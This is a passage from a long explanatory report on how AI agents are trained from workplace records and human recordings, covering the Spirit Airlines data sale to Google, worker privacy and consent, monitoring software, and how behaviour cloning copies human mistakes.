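Parts of this archive come close to being trajectories, even without any recorded clicks. Suppose Spirit's booking site rejected a valid voucher. An IT ticket would describe the fault, a Teams thread would show people working out the cause, and the software history would contain the code before and after the repair, along with a reviewer's comments. The Next Web argues that Google was paying for this chain from problem to result, and that text from the web can't supply it.

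### Staff had less protection than passengers

Members and staff of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA discovered the plan "buried in the Spirit Airlines bankruptcy filing", according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. Spirit filed the auction result at 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. the following Monday. The union's objection postponed the final hearing from 19 August to September, and negotiations then delayed it further.

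AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google* reports that the union argued disciplinary correspondence and payroll histories had weaker protection than customer data. The wording of the August agreement supports this, because it defined the information to remove as anything someone could reasonably associate with "a consumer" and didn't mention employee privacy. The sale included personnel files but excluded customer profiles.

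Google also had considerable control over de-identification, the removal or masking of details that link a record to a person. It could choose the firm, would pay for the work, and could comment on the process. The firm had to meet the standard in California's consumer privacy law and a federal standard for health data, while preserving "referential integrity", the links between records. If the firm replaced a mechanic's name with the code 4127, the same code would appear on the mechanic's emails, time cards and support tickets. Those links make the archive useful for training, but they also make it easier to identify the mechanic.

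Other unions also objected, as did a party that said the sale wrongly included its intellectual property, according to Patterson Belknap's *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*. About 120 members of Congress raised concerns in October, but the court's privacy ombudsman recommended approval that month, provided the sale excluded passengers' personal information.

### What Google agreed to

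The flight attendants' union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google accepted new terms. Three sources each describe some of these terms: *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026), *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026), and *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026).

| | August agreement | November terms |
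|---|---|---|
| Emails, chats, code and operations data | Included | Mostly still included |
| Personnel records | Included | Excluded, among them medical, drug-test, disciplinary, payroll and grievance records |
| De-identification | By a firm Google chooses, to Google's satisfaction | To a higher standard, with an independent reviewer chosen in consultation with unions |
| Re-identification | A promise not to do it intentionally | A ban on attempting it |
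| Handling | Google may pass the data to others who accept the same promise | Google must keep the data confidential and process it in a secure environment |

An independent monitor will also oversee how Google handles the data. The confidentiality term may restrict Google's freedom to pass the records on, but the reports don't say whether it replaces the August clause.

Removing the personnel files was the union's clearest gain, because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at masking names. But it doesn't remove the same facts from emails and Teams messages. The sale probably still includes the email in which a supervisor complained about a flight attendant whose performance review was removed. It probably also includes a Teams message asking a colleague to cover a shift during chemotherapy, unless the de-identification firm catches it.

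Judge Sean Lane found that the procedures for preparing the data complied with applicable data protection laws. He didn't have to decide whether employees could have stopped the sale, since their unions had already settled. According to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026), a union made its withdrawal conditional on a written order that matched its agreement. Another bankrupt company can point to the judge's approval, but staff without a union might struggle to get the same terms.

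### Does a market in old emails encourage hoarding?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, supported the union in a brief to the court. It argued that if employers can sell worker data, they have a reason to "collect as much data as possible and store it indefinitely" (quoted in EPIC's notice of a *Seattle Times* article). Two EPIC lawyers made the case at more length in October, before the final terms, in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026).

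Their argument starts with the imbalance of power at work. Most American employees have no union and can lose their jobs for almost any reason, so they can't easily refuse a new monitoring tool. Until now, employers weighed the usefulness of old messages against the cost of storing them and the risk of a leak. Being able to sell the messages gives employers another reason to keep everything, including messages about health, religion or organising a union. The employees who wrote them aren't paid for the sale, even though they bear much of the risk.

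Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji also objected that employees couldn't enforce Google's promise not to re-identify them, because they weren't parties to the contract. The November terms add outside oversight, which partly addresses this problem. If the court's order includes those terms, the union could probably ask the court to enforce them. But a flight attendant who suspects a breach would still have trouble finding out what Google did with the data.

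The strength of the incentive to keep records for sale depends on who can sell them. Spirit had kept employee records from 1986 and emails from 2018, long before this auction, so companies clearly keep records for other reasons. The $10 million price was also low, at about 1.7 cents a message even if the rest of the archive was worth nothing. A company that gave itself a 5% chance of ending up like Spirit would value a possible sale at about $500,000, before storage costs and legal risk, and few managers would redesign their record-keeping for that amount.

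The incentive would be much stronger for a healthy company that could sell every year's messages to several developers. EPIC's warning is therefore more convincing when applied to a general market in workplace records than to bankruptcy sales alone. Lenders could also consider a company's archive when deciding how much to lend it, which would give even a struggling company a reason not to delete anything.

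### What the creditors are owed

A bankrupt company can't pay everyone, so it sells what it has and distributes the proceeds in an order set by law. Spirit sold its records under the same part of bankruptcy law that companies use to sell buildings or equipment, which lets the buyer take an asset free of the seller's debts. The argument for allowing the sale is that Spirit owns the emails and code because it paid its staff to produce them, and that refusing the sale would have taken $10 million from people Spirit had already failed to pay. The airline made a version of this argument when it welcomed the settlement as part of its effort to "maximize value for its creditors", as Shepardson reports.

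It is a good argument about who should get the money from a lawful sale, but it doesn't settle whether the sale should be lawful, because creditors can't claim rights that the company never had. Spirit excluded customer profiles, which shows that a valuable record isn't automatically for sale. The archive also contains messages from suppliers and other outsiders, whom Spirit never paid to write anything.

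Spirit's former employees may also be its creditors. Six of them filed a proposed class action on behalf of about 17,000 people, arguing that Spirit failed to give the 60 days' notice that federal law requires for mass layoffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Spirit Airlines Workers Bring Class Suit Over Abrupt Layoffs* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Spirit Layoff Suit Puts Spotlight on Labor Rights in Bankruptcy* explains that payments for layoffs during a bankruptcy usually rank ahead of many other debts. Blocking a data sale could therefore leave the airline with less money to pay its former employees.

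Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) reports that lenders are paid first and that the people who wrote the messages get none of the money. In this case they probably did not lose much, because all $10 million split among the 17,000 would have been less than $600 each.

### Washington's proposed ban

A bill in Washington State, the Worker Data Privacy Act, would prohibit employers from selling workplace records, even after de-identification, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026). Its sponsor, state representative Mary Fosse, says current law lets employers treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

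A ban would mean nobody had to judge whether de-identification had worked. It would also protect people without a union to negotiate for them, which is why the Washington State Labor Council supports a law. But it would also stop companies from selling records that pose little risk to anyone. A history of software changes with every name removed is much less sensitive than an inbox, but both could be useful for training.

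The bill might also cover employers that train their own models, though this is less clear than its ban on sales. Wilkins describes the bill as an effort to stop companies reusing workplace messages for internal or outside AI, so it could affect programmes like Meta's.

As of early December 2026, the bill was still a proposal, and Washington's record suggests it may not pass quickly. *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* (Kaste, 2026) reports that more than 20 states have adopted general privacy laws modelled on a bill first introduced in Washington in 2019, but that Washington itself hadn't passed one by August. A state ban might not have stopped the Spirit sale anyway, because a federal court in New York handled it and most of the airline's staff probably worked outside Washington.

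### Uploading work from a previous job

The Washington proposal regulates employers, but workers can also provide their old work to AI developers directly. For example, OpenAI asked contractors for their past work, excluding anything confidential, in a request that became public in January 2026.

The main difference from the Spirit case is ownership. Spirit said it owned the records it was selling, but people who upload their old work may not own it. In the United States, an employer usually owns what its employees produce as part of their jobs. An old slide deck may therefore belong to a former employer, and having written it or kept a copy doesn't by itself give someone the right to share it. An employer can always give permission, and freelancers may own more of their past work, depending on their contracts.

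Confidentiality is a separate problem. Many employees sign confidentiality agreements that still bind them after they leave, and trade secret law can apply even without one. A consultant who uploads a spreadsheet for setting hotel prices can delete the hotel's name and replace its sales figures, but the formulas may be the valuable secret. Removing those too would leave little for an agent to learn from. Even with nothing confidential left in it, the spreadsheet may belong to the consulting firm.

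The contractor has to make these judgements, usually without the old employer knowing. Spirit's sale had a public notice, a court hearing and, eventually, an independent reviewer. But a former employer, and the clients and colleagues who appear in the file, can't object to an upload they haven't heard about. If the employer finds out, it could pursue the contractor for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and perhaps the developer for acquiring its secrets.

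Unlike Spirit's staff, contractors who upload their own past work at least choose to take part and are paid for it. A developer could keep those advantages and avoid most of the legal risk by paying the consultant to build a new pricing spreadsheet for an imaginary hotel, because people can generally take their skills to a new job even when they have to leave their files behind. The new spreadsheet would cost more than an old one and lack some of the messiness of real work, but a screen recorder could capture every step of building it.

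## What do the recordings reveal, and can people refuse?

Recordings can reveal private information even when the task is made up. For example, a text from a doctor might pop up while a consultant is being recorded rebuilding a pricing spreadsheet for an imaginary hotel. Each kind of recording reveals different information, often about people who never agreed to be recorded.

### Screens, keys and mice

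A screenshot copies everything on display, whether or not the task needs it. Along with the button the developer cares about, it can capture a test result in a browser tab or a colleague's message about a divorce. Keystroke logs can also reveal what the screen hides, such as the characters of a password, which usually appear as dots.

Several weeks of ordinary screen recordings also reveal a person's habits. LongNAP, the model that Shaikh and colleagues trained to predict people's next actions on their phones, writes notes about each person as it works. The notes that improved its predictions read like profiles. One participant's notes describe someone who studies a map of houses in one area by day and switches between social media apps at night. Another's describe someone who habitually fills in surveys and manages a Yahoo inbox. The researchers left checking the notes' accuracy to future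 work.

People also type in recognisable rhythms. TypeNet, a system that Acien and colleagues described in 2021, identifies typists from how long they hold each key and pause between keys. Its equal error rate on physical keyboards was 2.2%, meaning that it accepted 2.2% of impostors when set to reject the same share of genuine users. That is accurate enough to check whether an anonymous log belongs to one suspected employee, but much weaker for searching a whole company, because a search of 10,000 people would produce about 220 false matches. Mouse movements can also distinguish people, though usually less reliably.

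Developers don't always need this timing. OpenCUA's finished training examples leave it out, while CUA-Suite's recordings keep it. A developer training an agent to fill in forms could delete the timing and lose very little, but smooth mouse control requires the mouse's path and speed.

### What a head-mounted camera shows about its wearer

A camera worn on the forehead doesn't film the wearer's face, so the wearer may feel anonymous. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such video still reveals about the wearer. The tests used 5,625 clips from Ego-Exo4D, a research dataset in which each activity is filmed both from the wearer's viewpoint and from outside, and 4,000 clips from Charades-Ego, an older dataset that people filmed at home. The clips come from about 950 people.

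The benchmark has seven tasks. Three ask a model to guess the wearer's gender, race and age group. The other four ask it to search a collection for matching footage, and the researchers score these searches with a hit rate:

$$\text{HR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{top}_k(x_i)\cap M_i \neq \emptyset\,\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ clips, $\text{top}_k(x_i)$ is the list of the $k$ closest matches the model finds, and $M_i$ is the set of correct answers. With $k=1$, the model gets a point only if its first choice is right. The team tested existing models as they were, then fine-tuned some of them on labelled clips from Ego-Exo4D. These are the best results on the clips from that dataset:

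| Task | Guessing | Existing models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 61% | 73% | 72% |
| Race | 54% | 65% | 72% |
| Age group | 79% | 80% | 81% |
| Another clip by the same wearer | 0.6% | 5% | 81% |
| A clip that shows the wearer from outside | 0.6% | 7% | 50% |
| A clip from the same place | Not given | 29% | 89% |
| The same moment, filmed from outside | 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

For gender, race and age, "guessing" means always naming the most common group. Compared with that, the age result is almost worthless and the gains for gender and race are modest. Existing models did badly at recovering identity and place until the researchers fine-tuned them, although the paper's abstract implies that they can recover both with 70–80% accuracy.

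The fine-tuned models are more worrying because if a model can tell that two clips come from the same person, one clip with a name attached is enough to name the rest. The 81% probably overstates how well the models recognise people, because a second clip counted as correct even if the wearer filmed it in the same place, so a model could sometimes succeed by recognising the kitchen. An employer with security cameras could put a face to an anonymous recording by matching it to footage of the wearer. This kind of matching worked half the time on Ego-Exo4D and 45% of the time on Charades-Ego, a dataset the models had not trained on. Fine-tuning requires paired footage, which a stranger would struggle to assemble but a company that films its staff from both angles would already have.

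Li and colleagues found that one model relied heavily on the wearer's hands to predict these traits. Robot developers can't blur the hands, because they are paying for recordings of hand movements.

Wearable cameras also record everyone else in the room. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023), a survey of the field, attributes the main risk to people being able to leave these cameras on all day as they move around. It calls research on privacy in such video exploratory, probably because few people then wore a camera.

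### Can a trained model repeat what it learned from?

Private details can remain in a model after the recordings used to train it are deleted. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by generating a large amount of text and checking the passages most likely to be memorised against the training data. Some of the recovered passages contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document. Later experiments found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to repeat a passage that occurs many times in the training data.

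An agent is more likely to repeat what it was trained to produce. If a contributor typed a password, behaviour cloning teaches the model to type that password at that login page. The model also learns to produce the reasoning that OpenCUA adds to each step, so reasoning that mentions a patient's name would teach it the name. It is much less likely to reproduce a screenshot, because screenshots are only an input.

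A robot policy that outputs joint angles has no obvious way to reveal a face from its training recordings. World action models carry more risk because they also generate video, and researchers have made image generators produce near copies of some training pictures. None of these experiments tested a computer-use agent, so they don't show how often one would type a password from someone else's recording.

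Developers can limit memorisation with differential privacy, a guarantee that any one person's data barely affects the result of training. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in one person's records. For every set $S$ of models that the training procedure $A$ could produce, the guarantee requires

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less an attacker can learn about whether that person took part. Developers achieve this by capping each person's influence on every training step and adding random noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

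In workplace recordings, one person's secret can also appear in other people's records. If forty employees have the same message from Ben on their screens, removing any one employee's recordings changes little. The guarantee can therefore hold for each of them while the model still learns Ben's message from the other thirty-nine.

### How well do the safeguards work?

A list of approved applications is easy to explain and enforce, but approved applications can also show private material. Meta's list, for example, included Gmail. A browser can show a work form in one tab and a bank balance in the next. Developers can't simply exclude browsers, since nearly half of OpenCUA's data involves web applications.

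In addition to checks by contributors and human reviewers, OpenCUA used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate each task's sensitivity as none, low, medium or high. The model sometimes rated tasks too high, for example because a password box was visible even though nobody had typed in it. Wang and colleagues found human reviewers more precise but slower, and warn that reviewers may disagree with one another unless they follow strict guidelines.

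This design is sensible because each check can catch what the previous one missed. The automated step is its weak point because GPT-4o read written descriptions of the screen and the person's actions, so it could miss details the descriptions left out. Using GPT-4o also meant sending those descriptions to OpenAI, another outside company. Wang and colleagues don't say how much private material got past all the checks.

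Collecting less avoids some of these problems. The desktop version of NAPsack, a recording tool built by Shaikh and colleagues, can save screenshots only around the times when somebody clicks, scrolls or types. In their test, this cut the stored images from 295 to 76 megabytes without making the resulting descriptions worse. This method would still capture a medical letter that somebody scrolls through, though it would leave out one they read without touching the mouse.

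On-device filtering removes sensitive material before it leaves the computer or camera. Shaikh and colleagues suggest using a small local model to redact private information, or training the whole system on the user's own device. Neither the developer nor its contractors would then see the original. But the developer couldn't check what the filter had missed, and a company that wants to pool recordings from thousands of people still has to upload some data.

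Blurring faces protects bystanders only if it works on nearly every frame. At 30 frames a second, a colleague who is in view for ten minutes appears in 18,000 frames. If the software finds the face in 99.9% of them, about 18 frames are left unblurred, and one is enough to recognise somebody. Blurring faces also doesn't hide voices, name badges or the camera wearer's hands.

Secure servers are the main protection for the Screenomics phone recordings. Shaikh and colleagues had to use services their university had approved for personal and health data, so they reached Google's Gemini models through a vetted private connection. They trained their own models on machines the research team managed. They admit that an individual would find it very hard to take the same precautions. Secure servers keep outsiders away from the data, but the people who run them can still read it. The protection also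 depends on someone setting the permissions correctly, as Meta's exposure of its employees' recordings shows.

### Where monitoring software sends its data

*Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) examines whether employee trackers send data to anyone besides the employer. Researchers at Northeastern, Vanderbilt and Berkeley signed up to nine monitoring platforms as a boss and as an employee, then intercepted the apps' and websites' outgoing traffic. The nine included Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and Deputy, according to Northeastern Global News' *Workers' information shared with third-party companies, new research reveals* (2026). Hubstaff is the tracker that xAI told Grok's tutors to install.

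All nine platforms sent names, email addresses or other identifying details to outside companies. The researchers counted 121 cases, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, an advertising company. The platforms also sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses and pages visited, to 145 outside web domains, including one owned by the Russian search company Yandex. Three could track a worker's location at any time, even when the app was running in the background.

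Of the 121 cases, 76 involved managers' accounts and only 45 involved ordinary workers. Some recipients provide services such as customer support or payments, and may need certain details to do that. Deputy told the researchers that it sends its suppliers only the minimum necessary, most of it non-identifiable. The reported findings cover identifiers and web activity rather than screenshots or keystrokes, so they aren't evidence that anyone is passing on recordings that could train an agent.

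The findings show that employees can't rely on a privacy policy to find out where their data goes. Only two of the nine companies named the outside firms that receive it, and those lists left out some of the firms that the researchers observed receiving data. When the researchers sent their findings to Time Doctor 2, they got a reply written by a chatbot. They want lawmakers to ban selling worker data, sharing it, or keeping it indefinitely.

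### The reviewers who saw through Meta's glasses

In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that contractors in Nairobi were watching footage from Meta's smart glasses and labelling it to train Meta's AI. The contractors worked for Sama, an outsourcing company. They described seeing bank details and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Fortune (2026) quotes one of them as saying of the people filmed, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

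The footage came from the glasses' assistant. When somebody asks it about what they are looking at, the glasses capture an image and Meta stores it. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* says that contractors review and label these captures. People sometimes trigger the assistant by accident, according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, so the wearer may not have asked anything. Photos and videos that wearers take deliberately stay on their phones unless they share them, and Meta says it doesn't train on those, according to a question-and-answer sheet hosted by the retailer Sunglass Hut.

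Reports disagree about how well Meta disguised the footage. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* says Meta didn't anonymise it before review. In a lawsuit filed in March, consumers say some workers could see identifiable faces despite Meta's measures. Meta says it filters the data to help remove identifying information. Most likely, Meta used a filter that often failed, but on either account reviewers saw faces they weren't supposed to see.

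It is also unclear how much choice wearers had. The Decoder reported that they couldn't turn the processing off, while The Next Web describes people who had opted into sharing data for training. By September, one setting controlled whether Meta stored these images, let people review them and used them for training, according to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026). Wearers who find this setting can refuse, but it gives the people they record no choice.

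On 31 August, the plaintiffs expanded their lawsuit to cover people whom the glasses had filmed without their knowledge. Hong (2026) reports in *'Feeding the beast'* that the plaintiffs argue even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed can't have agreed to strangers overseas inspecting the footage, because nobody told the bystander this might happen. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The glasses have a small light that comes on during recording, but bystanders can't tell from it what the recording is for.

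Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the Swedish investigation, saying that Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama said that nobody had told it of any failure. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Naftali Wambalo, co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, believes Meta was retaliating against workers who had spoken out. Meta hasn't responded to that claim, and the timing alone doesn't prove it. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was closing down. Whatever Meta's reason, reviewers at other companies have seen that job losses can follow when people in their position talk to journalists. Outsiders would know very little about this footage if Sama's workers hadn't done so.

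### What would count as consent?

Consent to being recorded means little unless people know what the recording is for, agree to a specific use, can refuse without a penalty and can later change their minds. Countries differ on whether consent also provides a legal basis for the recording.

Many of the factory workers in India who wore cameras didn't know what the footage was for, so any consent they gave couldn't have been informed. Meta's employees knew roughly what their recordings were for but had no way to opt out short of resigning. Few people can easily give up a salary, and the next employer may also use a tracker. A 2025 survey by ExpressVPN found that about 78% of American employers use online monitoring tools, though ExpressVPN sells privacy software, so the true figure may be lower.

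Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps employees organise, says in Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) that employers often try out more intrusive kinds of data collection on the workers with the least power. If so, developers can most easily get recordings from the people whose consent is least meaningful.

Employees who accept security monitoring haven't thereby agreed to help build a product, especially one that might do their jobs. An employer could reply that it owns the computers and that staff have accepted security monitoring for years without being asked each time. That is a fair argument for some monitoring, because a company has to be able to investigate a data breach without the culprit's consent. But the company could get its training data from volunteers, whereas an investigation can't depend on people volunteering.

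Bystanders are in a weaker position to refuse because usually nobody asks for their consent. An employer can ask its staff to sign a consent form, but not every customer who emails them. A contributor could ask everyone present in a private home or a small workshop, but that is impossible on a busy street. The developer must then either remove people from the footage or not use it.

Agreement to one use of a recording can also be treated as agreement to every use. Many of the people in Ego-Exo4D had never reported their gender, race or age to the dataset's creators. For the *EgoPrivacy* benchmark, Li and colleagues paid online workers to watch the outside footage and label these traits. They had a good reason, which was to expose a privacy risk, but somebody with worse motives could do the same thing with the same footage. A participant who agreed to appear in a research video probably didn't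 expect either use.

Withdrawal is easiest before training. A developer that has kept track of whose recordings are whose can delete a person's recordings on request. Thorough de-identification destroys the link between people and their recordings, which is why Meta told employees it couldn't find their records. A trusted third party could keep the key that connects names to recordings, so that the developer can act on a request without knowing who is who. If the developer publishes the dataset, as Wang and colleagues and Build AI did, it can delete its own copy but not the copies others have downloaded.

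Developers cannot delete a recording from one place in a trained model, because each training example slightly changes a very large number of weights. The only sure way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it, which no developer will do for every request. Faster methods try to adjust the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the recording, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. Developers could more practically promise to leave the recording out of the next model and stop using the old one by a fixed date. Contributors would have to know in advance that withdrawal meant only this.

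### Payment, unions and the Ego4D standard

Paying people is a strong answer to these objections when they know the purpose of the recording and can turn the work down. Adults accept risks for money in many jobs, and somebody who films her own housework for a fee may have made a good decision. Stopping her because she is poor would only take away that income. But a factory worker who is paid extra may still not know where the video goes, and the person filming can't sell the privacy of others, such as a sister who walks through the kitchen.

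Collective bargaining deals better with the imbalance of power. A union can hire experts to read the terms, and it can refuse on behalf of people who would be afraid to do so alone. The flight attendants' union got personnel records removed from Google's purchase of Spirit's archive, which no single flight attendant could have done. Negrón says many employers already consult employee boards about how they use monitoring tools. Organising can be risky, though. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose employer counted her minutes with each patient, told the Associated Press that she went on medical leave, tried to help form a union and then lost her job. A collective agreement can suit most employees but harm a few, such as someone hiding an illness, so it should keep each person's right to stop the recording. Bystanders outside the company have no say in these negotiations.

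Ego4D, a research dataset that Grauman and colleagues presented in 2022, is a model for handling consent and privacy. It contains about 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries. The universities that collected it used different procedures but generally followed their own research policies, including ethics review where relevant. The people wearing the cameras gave informed consent, could ask questions and withdraw at any time, and could review and redact their own video. Researchers were typically required to get consent from everyone in the footage. Otherwise, they filmed in public places and blurred faces and other identifying details.

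This is much better than what most of the workers in India got, and it covers bystanders as well as wearers. But people who withdraw can't remove their footage from models that other laboratories have already trained, and *EgoPrivacy* suggests that blurring faces may not keep the wearer anonymous.

At the pace Figure reported in August, its app takes in as much video as the whole of Ego4D in about two hours, so companies could object that the procedure is too slow for them. They could still adopt the parts that matter most to a contributor, which are an honest explanation and a chance to review the recording before sharing it. Neither requires a university, and OpenCUA provided both on a modest budget. Its contributors chose the tasks they demonstrated, so they could close their email first. An employer that records whole working days would need agreement from everyone who writes to its staff.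 It has no practical way to get that, so it would have to remove their messages or leave the inbox out of the recording.

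## Do agents copy the mistakes of the people they learn from?

A policy trained by behaviour cloning learns to copy people's mistakes, such as hesitating, taking detours, opening the wrong menu and skipping safety checks, unless the developer removes those examples or corrects for them. Using recordings from many people partly averages out random errors, but not bad habits that most of them share.

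### What behaviour cloning rewards

Suppose a company records its clerks approving invoices. Before paying, a clerk should compare the bank details on the invoice with the supplier's record, in case a fraudster has changed them. The clerk opens the record in 70% of the recordings and goes straight to "Approve" in the other 30%.

Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. For $n$ recordings of $T$ steps each, that is

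$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi\big(a_t^i \mid s_t^i\big)$$

Here $s_t^i$ is what clerk $i$ saw at step $t$ and $a_t^i$ is what the clerk did. The formula doesn't depend on whether the action was good. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allow the "expert" to be any policy, good or bad, and judge the learner by how close its results come to the expert's.

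Let $p$ be the probability that the policy skips the check. Its average loss at that step is

$$L(p) = -0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.3$, where it is about 0.61. A more careful policy that skipped the check only 1% of the time would have a loss of about 1.39, so training would push it towards skipping more often. An agent that samples its actions from the trained policy therefore skips the check about 30% of the time, as the clerks did.

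Developers can also turn off random sampling so that the agent always takes the most likely action. Wang and colleagues tested OpenCUA this way. In this example, such an agent would always check the bank details, but it would never check them if 60% of the clerks had skipped that step.

A robot experiment comes close to this example. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset in which one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the simulated robot put a can in the right bin, and in the other it threw the can away. A policy that cloned both kinds put the can in the bin 64% of the time, while faithful copying would give about 50%. The 64% is somewhat high because it comes from the best version saved during training.

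### How small errors add up

Even a low error rate adds up over a long task. If an agent makes a mistake on 2% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of completing a 40-step task without one is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%. For a task of 18.6 steps, the average length in OpenCUA's dataset, the chance is about 69%.

A mistake also changes what the agent sees next. If it opens a menu that no clerk ever opened, no recording shows the way back, and it is more likely to make another mistake. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

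$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$J$ is the total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. $\pi^*$ is the human's policy, and $\epsilon$ is how often the learner errs in situations the human would reach. $T$ appears twice because the agent has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can lead to errors in all the remaining steps. In the 40-step example, an agent would spend an average of 0.8 steps in error if it always recovered immediately, and about 13 if it never recovered.

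Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a policy on human demonstrations, lets it run, and asks the human what to do in each situation it reached. The developer adds those answers to the dataset, trains again on everything, and repeats the process. The agent's own wrong turns are then in the training data, along with the way back. The guarantee becomes

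$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best policy on the data from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the human then takes over. When a click on "Back" undoes the mistake, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. When the agent has already sent the money, $u$ may be large and DAgger helps less.

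DAgger needs a person who can still answer questions. It would be hard to ask a tailor who wore a camera for two weeks how to rescue a seam that a robot has started crookedly. DAgger also teaches the agent to return to what people do, so if 30% of the clerks' new answers skip the bank check, the agent learns to skip it too. OpenCUA gets some of the same benefit with less work by keeping recordings in which contributors corrected their own mistakes. But Wang and colleagues found that raising the agents' limit from 50 steps to 100 usually helped little. Many tasks didn't need the extra steps, and agents often wasted them in loops because they were bad at noticing their own errors.

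Later theory is more favorable to plain cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that being able to question the expert doesn't help in the worst case. Foster and colleagues show that, with the logarithmic loss above, the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between the copy's and the expert's length-adjusted scores didn't widen as tasks got longer.

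That result assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, but the clerks vary in what they do. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. Developers therefore still have good reason to collect examples of recovery from mistakes, especially for long tasks.

### The brake light

An agent can also copy a good driver's actions and learn the wrong reason for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that learns from video of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives the car itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn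 to brake for what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives better.

De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, now better known as causal confusion. They reproduced it in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it hadn't trained on, but worse at playing. A developer who checks only how well a policy predicts people's actions could therefore choose the one that performs worse.

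They found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with a realistic driving game. A policy given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it, but it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. People usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so repeating the last action is an easy way to predict the next one.

In a screen recording, the mouse pointer is a similar trap, which is why OpenCUA's screenshots come from before it moved.

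The background of a picture can mislead a robot too. In *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm learned to take a book from a shelf by pulling it out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The horizontal demonstrations more often had a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and succeeded in only 44% of attempts. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised this to 84%.

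De Haan and colleagues' solution is to train one network with random parts of its input hidden, so that it learns a policy for each combination of clues. The developer then finds the right combination by asking an expert about the situations where those policies disagree most, or by running the policies and seeing which earns the most reward. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people look, which should make the policy rely on the pedestrian rather than the light. An ordinary recording doesn't include gaze data, or the expert answers or trial runs that the first method needs.

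### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

Mandlekar and colleagues also ran what became the standard comparison of good and bad demonstrators, using a benchmark called robomimic. Six people steered a simulated robot arm remotely, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of several tasks. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. In one task the robot moved a can to a bin, and in a harder one it fitted a square nut onto a rod. The researchers trained one policy that saw only the current moment and another with a memory of recent steps. These are their success rates:

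| Demonstrators | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| Adequate | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Inexperienced | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

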